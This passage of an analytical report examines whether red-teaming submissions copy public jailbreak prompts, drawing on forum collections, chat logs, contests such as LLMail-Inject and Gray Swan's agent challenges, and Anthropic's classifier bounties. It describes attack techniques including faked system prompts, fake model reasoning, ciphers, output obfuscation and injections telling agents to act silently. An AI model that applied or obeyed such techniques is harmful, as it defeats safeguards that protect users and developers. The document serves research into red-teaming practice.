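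Twenty-eight accounts, or 3.5% of the total, were active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreak prompts each. They could be responsible for up to 18% of the prompts. The busiest account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Three accounts posted all 61 jailbreak prompts on one of the six Discord servers. People like these would be obvious recruits for a red team, and some of their submissions might then resemble public prompts they had written themselves.

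Most of the 803 accounts posted none of the famous templates in the 11 main groups, only prompts that belong to smaller groups or to none. The numbers of accounts that contributed to each main group add up to 284, and an account that contributed to two groups counts twice, so at most 35% of the accounts posted anything in those groups.

Inventing a jailbreak does not seem to take much expertise. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreak prompts, and even inexperienced participants often succeeded. Some used patterns that were missing from the researchers' own list. Participants may well have heard of public prompts such as DAN beforehand, so the study can't rule out that these influenced them. Still, the results make it less plausible that an outside red team would need public prompts to produce a working attack, at least against the models of 2023.

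### How prompts travel

New templates usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The "Basic" group, for example, began with a post on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and its variants started to appear on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Templates reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

This changed in September 2023, when websites began to supply more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts. Two of the latest large groups of prompts, "Exception" and "Narrative", appeared only on the website FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to the rise of prompt-sharing sites, where users had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a kind of service.

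Some of the apparent migration could reflect a growing number of people tagging erotic or violent role play as jailbreaks, while the sharing of reusable templates changed less. FlowGPT was also the source of the 1,036 role-play stories that *JailbreaksOverTime* discarded, and the most distinctive words of its two groups include "explicit", "char" and "rpg".

Most templates didn't spread widely. On average, the small groups appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on the prompts that work and forget the others.

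Their tests only weakly support this explanation. On an early version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 main groups averaged a 68.5% attack success rate, compared with 64.4% for 129 randomly chosen prompts from the remaining groups. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and half of those came from Discord. A patient red-teamer could thus have found very strong prompts that hardly anyone else was using and that would look original to a client who knew only the famous templates.

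### Prompts that users keep to themselves

The "Anarchy" group, whose prompts introduce an amoral character, took much longer to spread. It began on Discord on April 3, 2023, and reached the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. In Discord discussions, Shen and colleagues found users asking each other not to post the prompts on public platforms because the developers might notice them there.

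This makes it difficult to claim that a prompt is unpublished, because a search that finds nothing only shows that the prompt wasn't in the places searched on that day. Suppose a contestant had copied an "Anarchy" prompt from Discord and submitted it to a competition in June 2023. The organiser could have searched Reddit and all three websites without finding it, and when the first Reddit copy appeared in late August, the contestant would have looked like the inventor.

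Repeating the search some months later might turn up an older Discord post, but it can't find every post. Shen and colleagues found their six servers through a public directory, so anybody could have joined them, and they measured delays only for groups of prompts that eventually reached another platform. Prompts shared only among friends in private would not appear in the data.

The developer may also have seen a prompt that was never posted on Reddit. The people on the server presumably typed it into ChatGPT, so OpenAI had a record of it and may have trained on it.

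Rewriting a prompt with a language model can disguise its source and can also turn a failed prompt into one that works. Yu and colleagues built a program in which a language model repeatedly edits a failed jailbreak prompt and tests the result. The program turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into ones that elicited harmful content.

### Are the prompts in chat logs more varied?

Chat logs show what people typed when they were trying to get an answer, rather than what they chose to share on forums. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) searched two published sets of logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for jailbreak techniques, then combined those techniques into attacks for safety training.

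The search began with single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged. A lightly safety-trained model answered the prompts, and a classifier kept the 16,854 that got a harmful answer. The researchers read about 200 of these and wrote down 35 techniques. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, marked known techniques, and described any that seemed new. Finally, the researchers merged techniques whose descriptions had similar embeddings.

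They applied the same kind of analysis to other sources, including 666 forum prompts from the first version of the study by Shen and colleagues.

| Source | Prompts | Different techniques | Techniques per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M logs | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.5 |
| WildChat logs | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.9 |
| Both logs together | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Forum prompts | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| Templates from TrustLLM, a benchmark | 1,400 | 280 | 3.2 |

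*WILDTEAMING at Scale* concludes that the logs contain the richest set of techniques. The logs contain 11 times as many techniques as the forum prompts, but they also contain 25 times as many prompts. A fair comparison would count the techniques in a random sample of 666 log prompts, to match the number of forum prompts.

The totals don't reveal what that count would be. Each technique occurs in at least one log prompt, and a given prompt has a 666 in 16,854 chance of being picked, so the expected count is at least

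$$5{,}688 \cdot \frac{666}{16{,}854} \approx 225.$$

It could be much higher, since common techniques would almost certainly appear in the sample. The two logs are of similar size, which allows a rough estimate. Together they contain 1.77 times as many techniques as each does on average. If halving the sample always divided the number of techniques by 1.77, a sample of 666 would contain about 400, fewer than the 510 from the forums. That estimate may well be too low, because the two logs come from different services and combining them adds more variety than doubling one would. Still, the published numbers give no good reason to think that prompts from the logs are more varied than the same number from the forums.

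The count also depends on how GPT-4 separated one technique from another. If the merging treated all the rows alike, only 741 of the 5,688 techniques occur in both logs (2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688). The users of the two services may have behaved that differently, but it seems more likely that GPT-4 often described the same trick in different ways and the merging step did not combine the descriptions. Either way, the 5,688 techniques are not comparable with the ten patterns that Yu and colleagues found in their public prompts, because the techniques are divided far more finely.

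*WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists several techniques as not systematically documented before, including putting a content warning in front of the harmful material, blaming the model for not complying, and hiding the harm in humour. The last resembles the "joke" pattern in Yu and colleagues' list, which came from public prompts. So a technique can be missing from the research literature and still be familiar to people on forums.

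Many of the log prompts may also not be what a forum user would call jailbreaks. The filters select prompts that get a harmful answer from a weakly protected model, and a rude or explicit request can do that without any special technique. *JailbreaksOverTime* used WildChat as a source of ordinary prompts and checked by hand the 1,200 that had drawn a toxic answer from a different model. Only 54 (4.5%) were jailbreaks. The two projects used different filters and probably different definitions, so the same share need not apply to the 16,854. But such a low share suggests that the logs mostly show how people phrase forbidden requests, and that templates are a small part of them.

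Users in the logs presumably pasted some of those templates from forums. The technique counts don't separate pasted templates from original ones, so they don't measure how much these users invented themselves.

The release of the logs also made all these prompts public, including any that their authors had never posted anywhere.

### What has replaced the early collections

JailbreakChat is no longer maintained. Shen and colleagues observed that the site stopped adding prompts after May 2023, and *JailbreaksOverTime* reports that maintenance ended in 2024. Its prompts survive in internet archives and research datasets. Shen and colleagues planned to update their collection twice a year, but the last change to their online repository was on December 24, 2024.

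Newer datasets often reuse the old prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* came out in 2025, but its prompts are from February to December 2023. It combines material from JailbreakChat, Shen and colleagues' collection and WildChat. Damianakis and Psounis assembled a large prompt-injection collection in 2026, but it leaves out datasets devoted to jailbreaks.

People have continued to trade jailbreak prompts on Discord and Reddit. Pillar Security's *Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow*, an undated list, puts a Discord server called BASI first. The server's founder, who uses the name Pliny the Prompter, is well known as a red-teamer, and members frequently share new jailbreaks there. The list also recommends a Reddit forum named after DAN. Pillar Security mentions tens of thousands of accessible attack texts but doesn't explain how it arrived at that number. The company sells protection against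 such attacks, so it has some interest in a large number.

The age of the research collections wouldn't matter much if public templates hardly changed. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured the change by training a detector on the first month of its data and not retraining it. The detector missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The paper points out that this drift is slow, and most of the later prompts evidently still resembled the early ones. But three quarters of the benchmark's jailbreaks come from the same 76 templates, which would make the drift look slower than it was if people on Discord were already using other templates. The data also end in December 2023, so they can't show how much public templates have changed in the almost three years since.

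## What participants submit in open red-teaming competitions

Counting identical submissions is the simplest way to look for copying in a competition. Damianakis and Psounis found that 48.8% of the records in their merged datasets were exact duplicates, but most of those records came from TaskTracker, a research dataset, so the figure is weak evidence about contestants. The table separates TaskTracker from the 2024 SaTML contest, a capture-the-flag event (a security competition in which attackers try to get a hidden secret). The third row is the total minus both.

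| Source | Records | Distinct texts | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 321,888 | 4,190 | 98.7% |
| SaTML contest | 131,637 | 47,682 | 63.8% |
| The other 18 datasets | 414,849 | 392,626 | 5.4% |
| Total | 868,374 | 444,498 | 48.8% |

Each distinct text in the SaTML contest occurs 2.8 times on average. The repeats could come from players copying one another or resending their own prompts. A model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and a player with a promising prompt may try it on several targets. If 100 players each wrote one prompt and sent it three times, two thirds of the submissions would be duplicates without any copying. Distinguishing the two explanations would require counting how many accounts sent each text.

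The third row also consists mostly of competition material. It includes 148,514 distinct texts from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which players tried to hijack an email assistant, and 221,900 from the password game Gandalf and a related game, Mosscap. Even if all the duplicates in that row came from these sources, less than 6% of the sources' records would be duplicates. But the organisers may have removed duplicates before publishing the data, so their players weren't necessarily more original than those at SaTML.

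Exact matching also misses edited copies. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 58,866 distinct templates from the first 66,723 submissions to LLMail-Inject's opening phase, so at most 12% of those submissions repeated an earlier template exactly. They still excluded the contest from their main statistics because its near-duplicate templates would have dominated the counts. Someone reading the submissions in order would presumably see the same attacks repeated with small changes, even though comparing hashes makes the players look highly original.

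Some submissions aren't attacks, especially in Mosscap. Most of the real attacks fail. Of the 196,196 distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and SaTML, 2.2% achieved their objective.

### Shared templates in the 2025 agent contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. The targets were AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a database or a shopping account. The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios. In one scenario, contestants had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

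Zou and colleagues looked for templates that worked in more than one scenario by embedding every successful single-message attack. They compared each attack with the 100 others whose embeddings were most similar, and linked pairs that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 and targeted different scenarios. A chain of linked attacks forms a cluster. The clusters they present each cover at least five scenarios and two models.

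Some of these templates were very effective. One has a slot for the harmful task, which contestants could fill with a plain request. That template produced violations in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Still, Zou and colleagues report that most successful attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and one model.

The method can miss a lot of reuse, though, because it doesn't link two attacks on the same scenario. If fifty people had pasted one public template into the medical scenario and used it nowhere else, no cluster would have appeared. The method can also miss a very popular template if its 100 nearest neighbours are all attacks on the same scenario.

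A bigger problem for measuring copying is that the analysis leaves out the 97% of attempts that failed. If developers have trained their models on public prompts, copied prompts should fail more often than new ones. Suppose that 60% of the attempts were copies, that 1% of the copies succeeded, and that 7% of the original attacks did. The overall success rate would be

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 7\% = 3.4\%,$$

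as in the contest. Copies would then make up only $0.6/3.4 \approx 18\%$ of the successes. These proportions are invented, but they show how a contest could consist mainly of copied prompts while its successful attacks looked mostly original.

Researchers also cannot tell from a cluster where its template came from, because the embeddings would look the same whether one contestant wrote the template and used it everywhere or several contestants took it from each other or from a website.

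One of the most common techniques was to fake a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), either adding an exception to one rule or replacing all the rules. Versions of this worked on every model and in every scenario. Other contestants inserted text that imitated the model's private reasoning, to make it seem that the model had already approved the request, or pretended that a new session had begun. All of these techniques fake the source of a text, which Damianakis and Psounis call structural spoofing.

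### Who contributed the shared templates

A later Gray Swan contest provides better evidence about who wrote the shared templates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attackers controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide the attack from the user in its final reply. Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded.

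Dziemian and colleagues removed a submission as a duplicate only if someone had already used exactly the same text on the same model in the same scenario. A text that a contestant tried on all 13 models therefore counts 13 times, and slightly different versions of a text tried on one model each count separately.

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and did not level off. The graph could look much the same whether contestants kept finding new ideas or kept applying a few good templates with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues link sharp rises for two of the models to the discovery of templates that worked widely.

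To find such templates, they linked successful attacks whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 and kept the five clusters that covered at least three scenarios.

| What the template does | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that cancels the usual guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
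| Uses lines and emojis to make new rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the model an invented ethical "alignment" | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless text and then gives commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four people, one for each of the first four clusters, contributed 98 of the 117 attacks, so most of the reuse in this table is contestants reusing their own templates. Any of the four may have started from something public, since imaginary worlds were already familiar from forum prompts in 2023, but they don't seem to have taken these templates from each other.

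The nine contributors to the last cluster could have copied one another, used a common source, or had the same idea independently, since hiding a command behind harmless text is a fairly obvious tactic. Dziemian and colleagues caution that contestants may have written similar templates because they all knew the same techniques.

The 117 attacks are 1.4% of all successes, or 4.4% if the search covered only the 2,679 attacks that the organisers selected for a benchmark. So relatively few successful attacks came from templates that worked almost unchanged across scenarios. However, a template that a contestant adapted thoroughly to each scenario could fall below the threshold, and the search left out templates that many people used in only one or two scenarios.

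The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, which is 340 a day over the two weeks of the main rounds. The other 414 made about 80 attempts each. A person could hardly write 340 different attacks a day from scratch, so the most active contestants must have edited, resent or automatically generated most of theirs. A developer will get fewer than 464 points of view from 464 participants.

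### Which techniques the contestants used

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by technique. A language model wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of the techniques in the submissions. The researchers grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, had another model condense the clusters into a short list, and edited the list by hand. The final list has 27 strategies, and the average attempt uses four.

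The most common tactic, used in 51% of attempts, was to give a seemingly valid reason for the harmful action. About 44% told the agent to act silently, 41% claimed to come from an authority or the user, and 30% faked a system prompt. Only 3% presented the task as a simulation, game or story, and 5% told the model that it was somebody else. Evidently, few attempts were adapted directly from the role-play templates that filled jailbreak forums in 2023, even though one of the most successful templates was a simulation.

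The most successful strategies were familiar from the earlier contest. Fake reasoning, which contestants had already used in spring 2025, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. The next two were telling the agent to switch off its critical thinking, and offering it rewards or threatening it with punishments. Dziemian and colleagues call these classic social engineering and point out that earlier research had discussed such tricks at length.

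Contestants may still have invented techniques that don't appear in the list. Reducing 1,000 clusters to 27 strategies merges rare techniques into common ones, and a contestant's new idea would probably have been rare. The success rates are also too close to identify a best technique, as 24 of the 27 fall between 3.0% and 4.3%. The choice of technique probably mattered less than how a contestant carried it out and on which model.

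A contest can produce thousands of successful attacks and still give the developer of a strong model only a few dozen that the model didn't already resist. The 2,679 attacks in the contest's benchmark include 344 that broke Gemini 2.5 Pro but 44 that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Those 44 were unusually valuable because 44% to 81% of them worked on each of the other models. The organisers also selected 276 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, and none of them worked on Opus 4.5.

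### A classroom contest with a count of DAN prompts

The contest at Sapienza University of Rome was much smaller, but its organisers recorded how often participants used a famous public template. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports that 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They worked mainly in Italian on nine tasks, such as extracting a secret word or getting information that could cause physical harm. The organisers labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand and found that the attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%).

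The share of attacks that resemble public prompts depends heavily on how broadly one counts.

| What is counted | Conversations | Share of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts | 22 | 1.6% |
| Having the model play a different AI | 240 | 17.6% |
| Role play of any kind | 331 | 24.3% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% |

The two middle rows count only attacks that combined role play with another technique, so the true totals may be higher. The 22 DAN conversations may not all be among the 240, because *Guarding the Guardrails* describes DAN as fictional framing combined with conflicting goals.

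Neither the 51% nor the 1.6% shows how much students rely on public prompts. The 51% figure is too broad to show copying, because many people think of asking a chatbot to pretend without any help. The 1.6% figure could miss students who copied a less famous template, or who translated one into Italian and changed the character's name.

Students were also free to use trigger strings that other researchers had found by automated search and published. The organisers counted 51 conversations (3.7%) in which students relied mainly on such strings. Together with the 22 DAN prompts, that makes 73 conversations (5.4%) in which a student clearly used published material. The true number may be higher, because the labels describe what an attack does, not where the student found it.

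The published material worked better than the rest, succeeding in 19 of those 73 conversations (26%) compared with 166 of the other 1,291 (13%). Minerva's developers may have done less to protect it from well-known attacks than the large companies do, which would make copying a sensible strategy. However, the numbers are small. DAN succeeded 7 times out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 53%, even if the conversations are treated as independent. The students also used DAN on only some of the tasks, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

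Independent invention may be common. In 36 of the 48 students' conversations, at least one attack was labeled as using only one technique, which was to give the request a harmless context such as academic research. Most of these students probably needed no source for this, because people often pretend to have a good reason when they ask for something forbidden, although they could all have learned it from forums or from their course.

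### Attacks on a live defence

LLMail-Inject provides the best evidence that contestants do more than reuse prompts from the standard collections. Its players attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences, including classifiers to detect injections, markings to help the model recognise untrusted text, and a detector that flagged when the model departed from the user's task. Players could see the result of each attack and revise it.

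Damianakis and Psounis labelled a random sample of 4,000 templates from the contest and compared them with 4,663 curated templates from benchmarks. They conclude that attackers facing a live defence prefer the mechanisms that are least common in benchmarks. The middle column of numbers below is an additional calculation that excludes the ASB benchmark, which supplies 2,000 of the curated templates by combining only five basic texts with 400 tool names.

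| Mechanism | Curated templates | Curated without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Removing ASB shrinks the difference in social engineering from 38 percentage points to 15 and reverses the small difference in output coercion. The differences in structural spoofing and obfuscation remain large, and labelling errors can't explain them either. After a correction based on the templates that the first author labelled by hand, the estimate for obfuscation in LLMail-Inject is 63% (95% interval: 58% to 68%).

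The contest's attacks were also more complex, with about 77% combining three or more mechanisms, compared with 24% of the curated templates. This is consistent with players starting with a simple attack and, when it fails, adding a disguise or a false sender until the attack works.

The defences could plausibly have caused the shift, since a classifier that reads plain text gives attackers a reason to disguise their prompts. The Gray Swan contest of 2026 allows a rough comparison, because its organisers asked developers to turn off any filters around their models. Only 9% of its attempts encoded or obfuscated the text, and fewer than 1% used another language to do so. Part of the gap is due to different definitions, as Damianakis and Psounis also count rewording and burying an instruction in noise as obfuscation. The two contests also had different tasks and players.

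The LLMail-Inject sample has other limitations. It covers only part of the first phase and overrepresents submissions that got the assistant to send an email. It also mixes scenarios with different defences, and there was no comparison group of players attacking an undefended assistant.

Even if the defences did cause the change, the attacks may already have been public. Researchers compiled the benchmarks, and they left out much of what people share on forums. Encoding a request, for example, is a well-known trick but rare in these benchmarks. The contest's players probably weren't mainly pasting in templates like DAN, though, because those rely on scenario framing, which only 4% of the labelled submissions used.

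The opposite result at Sapienza, where half of the conversations used impersonation or fiction, probably has more to do with the task than with the participants' originality. Students typed directly to a chatbot and often asked for content it was supposed to refuse, which is what the famous jailbreak templates are for. A character with no rules is of little use in an email that has to trick an assistant into sending a message. Players in injection competitions may therefore have copied public injections, even though few of their submissions contained public jailbreaks.

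### How rules and prizes affect copying

The 2025 agent contest had a prize pool of $171,800. It rewarded contestants for their total number of successful attacks, for reaching set numbers of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a target, none of which required them to invent a new attack.

Prizes for quantity make a reusable template very valuable. The template that broke 58% of the scenarios on one Gemini model also broke 50% and 45% on two others, and 33% on each of two further models. With 44 scenarios, this amounts to

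$$44 \times (0.58 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.33 + 0.33) \approx 96$$

successes if each combination of scenario and model counts once. A contestant could have collected them all by changing only the payload. Inventing 96 different attacks would have taken far longer and earned no more under such a count.

Speed prizes favour people who arrive with prompts they have already collected. Trying a public template takes less than a minute, so it makes sense to try several before thinking of anything new. A prize for the first break may also go to whoever pastes fastest if the target is weak. But when a target has survived thousands of attempts, the familiar prompts have presumably already failed, so the prize goes to someone who tried something different. An organiser who wants new attacks could put more of the prize money on targets that nobody has broken after the first few days.

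A prize for the shortest working prompt would discourage contestants from pasting long role-play templates, which averaged 555 tokens in the 2023 forum collection. But it would also make submissions harder to trace, because contestants would cut copied templates until hardly any of the original wording was left, and two people can easily write the same short command independently.

Prize money averaged about $2.80 per successful attack in the 2025 contest and $4.60 in the later one, which had a pool of $40,000. Both pools came to about $86 per participant. Leading contestants earned much more, but these small averages suggest why few people would spend a week developing one new technique.

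Other rules make exact copying harder. Dziemian and colleagues showed each contestant the models under random names, so contestants could not look up a prompt known to work on the model they were attacking. The scenarios also required a specific action, such as marking one particular email as read. A public template that ends with a request for forbidden text does not work there until someone edits it. Such rules lead contestants to submit variants instead of copies, which lowers the number of exact matches but does not necessarily make the underlying ideas newer.

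Time limits also affect what participants submit. The Sapienza students each produced about 28 conversations in two hours, or one every four minutes, though some branched off from earlier ones. Under that pressure, most people will use whatever comes to mind first. The agent contest lasted a month and introduced new scenarios every week, which left participants more time to experiment but also more time to read what others had posted.

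Contestants who share a chat channel can copy each other even when nobody uses older public prompts. A template posted in the channel on Monday may appear in fifty submissions by Friday. The developer then gets one new attack and 49 variants of it, but a comparison with last year's forum posts would classify all fifty as new. Organisers can limit copying by closing the channel or by giving most of the reward to the first person to submit a template. The second option requires them to decide what counts as the same template quickly enough to settle arguments over prize money.

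### Matching submissions with dated public prompts

The Gray Swan researchers compared successful attacks with each other. The Sapienza researchers classified attacks by technique, as did Damianakis and Psounis. None of them compared each submission with the prompts that were public on the day it arrived, which would directly measure how much contestants copy.

The evidence that most submissions are variants of public prompts is indirect. The techniques are nearly all familiar, contestants submit many near-duplicates, and the most active ones make far more attempts than they could write from scratch. This makes it very likely that most submissions are variants of earlier prompts, but the earlier prompt may be the contestant's own, as it was for four of the five shared templates in the 2026 contest. The only direct count of published material, 5.4% at Sapienza, is a minimum and comes from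 a single class of students.

A better study could use existing data, since the submissions to LLMail-Inject and SaTML are public, as are several collections of older prompts. The researchers would need to remove the payloads, include failed attempts, and know which submissions came from the same account. They would also need to estimate how often two texts match by chance, for instance by comparing the submissions with prompts written for an unrelated task.

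The dates of submissions would allow a stronger test. If contestants rely on a forum, submissions that resemble a template posted there mid-contest should be rare before the post and more common soon afterwards. If they had already been inventing the template on their own, the post should make little difference. The 2025 agent contest, with 1.8 million attempts in a month, is probably large enough for this test, but Gray Swan planned to keep its benchmark of attacks on a private leaderboard to stop models from being fitted to them. For the later contest, it gave the full data only to the British and American government institutes. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on the open models, so each could run part of the test itself.

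## What bounty hunters and specialist teams submit

A bounty hunter usually attacks a system that its developer has already hardened against known jailbreaks, and earns nothing for an attack that fails. Copying a prompt from a forum should therefore pay less than it does in a contest with weaker targets. The results of several bounties Anthropic has run on its Constitutional Classifiers partly confirm this. The most successful attacks did not include famous public prompts, but most used known techniques.

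### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten in detail despite an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer.

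To grade the answers, Anthropic asked a model without safeguards the same questions and made a checklist of the key points in its replies. Another model then compared each participant's answers with the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unprotected model. For one question that average was 9.2 points out of 12, so five points were enough.

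Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active and estimate that they worked 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Participants sent in 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 28 of them because 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject, and participants had replaced two with newer versions. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions at the required level of detail, and only nine contained answers to more than six. One seemed to succeed until Anthropic found that a software error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

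In a survey, the participants described familiar methods. They used role play, encodings, text inside images, prompt injection, and gradually escalating conversations. They also split harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts and asked other language models for help. These experts tried public templates such as DAN too, although Sharma and colleagues don't report how often.

Most of the successful reports used one of two strategies. In one, participants replaced the dangerous terms in the question with vague or harmless ones. In the other, they asked for very long answers, which covered many points on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues argue that both mainly exploited the grading, because an answer can mention many of the right terms without being much use for building a weapon. A developer would probably learn more from these reports about its checklist than about its classifiers.

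None of the successful attacks used the best-known universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues name two: "God-Mode", a public prompt by Pliny the Prompter, and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying. The payment rules they describe did not require original attacks, so anyone who got the answers with a public prompt could apparently have claimed the money. At least one of the 183 participants very likely tried, so the famous prompts most likely failed. Anthropic had prepared for them by training the classifiers partly on synthetic attacks that a model wrote from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.

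### An open challenge and the later bounties

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system of the same kind for a week. This time participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies were ciphers, role play, prompt injection, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

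An open event therefore produced a universal jailbreak within a week, while the invited participants had found none in two months. The two events differed too much to show that the public was more skilled. People in the open challenge could adjust their attacks much faster because an automatic grader showed whether an answer had passed. The bounty's target was also unusually strict, and would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website Claude.ai.

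Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on bounties for four later systems, with eight questions each and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. An answer still had to have half the detail of one from an unprotected model. They call an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
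|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| The final version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Together these bounties produced 21 high-risk attacks from almost 1.7 million queries, or about one in 80,000. In the 2025 agent contest, about one attempt in 29 succeeded. The rates aren't directly comparable because a contestant needed only one forbidden action and a bounty hunter needed six answers, but a developer who runs a bounty on a hardened system should expect few successful attacks. Each one can also take days of work. The four attacks that got answers to all eight questions on the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one on the second system took 100 hours.

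The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the first, participants would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past the older classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless text and have the model put it back together. Output obfuscation makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the question. The idea behind the second class was already known, though Cunningham and colleagues call these vulnerabilities novel. Sharma and colleagues had trained their prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and successful participants in the open challenge had used ciphers and substitute words.

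The attackers had found versions of a known technique that the safeguards still missed. These led Anthropic to replace the prompt classifier with one that reads the question and the answer together. An attack can reveal a serious weakness to a developer even when its technique isn't new.

Cunningham and colleagues ran some of their tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the classifiers' training data. Separating the data by person makes sense if red-teamers reuse their own templates, as some contestants did in the 2026 agent contest, but it doesn't help when two people have copied the same public prompt.

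### The sources of 28 jailbreaks

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, tested how much worse Claude models answer questions when the questions are wrapped in a jailbreak. Its appendix lists the source of each of the 28 jailbreaks used and labels each with one or more of six mechanisms, so readers can compare expert attacks with published ones.

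| Source | Jailbreaks | Labelled as an encoding | More than one mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| British and American government testers | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Already published | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 20 | 17 |

Zhu and colleagues count 19 of the 28 jailbreaks as ciphers, one fewer than have the encoding label. Bounty hunters and government testers supplied 20 of the 28, of which 15 have the encoding label and five have the prompt-injection label. Both are published families, and the studies that Zhu and colleagues cite for them date from 2022 to 2024. By this measure, all 20 expert attacks belong to a family that was already public.

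The six labels cover such broad mechanisms that almost any text attack will fit at least one. An attack can fit a label and still be original, as with an unusual cipher that no classifier has seen.

The appendix describes one bounty submission that uses the same standard encoding as a published attack in the set but adds a different framing, so it is close to a variant. One of the government testers' attacks combines a cipher with a DAN-style persona. Most of the other ciphers hide the text in ways that none of the eight published attacks uses. But those eight are a tiny part of what was public. Zhu and colleagues also left out the full templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't search for earlier versions.

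Fourteen of the 20 expert attacks combine at least two mechanisms, compared with three of the eight published ones. The players who faced a live defence in LLMail-Inject combined mechanisms in much the same way.

The table can't show what share of all bounty submissions used ciphers, because Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 to cover a broad range of techniques and so had reason to leave out near-duplicates. If 50 people had sent in roughly the same cipher, the set would probably contain it once.

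### A professional red team at Scale AI

Specialist firms sell red teaming to many developers, so their staff can take a technique from one client to the next. For example, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, experienced red-teamers attacked four defences built on a small open model, Llama 3 8B. Nearly all the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before the models were released.

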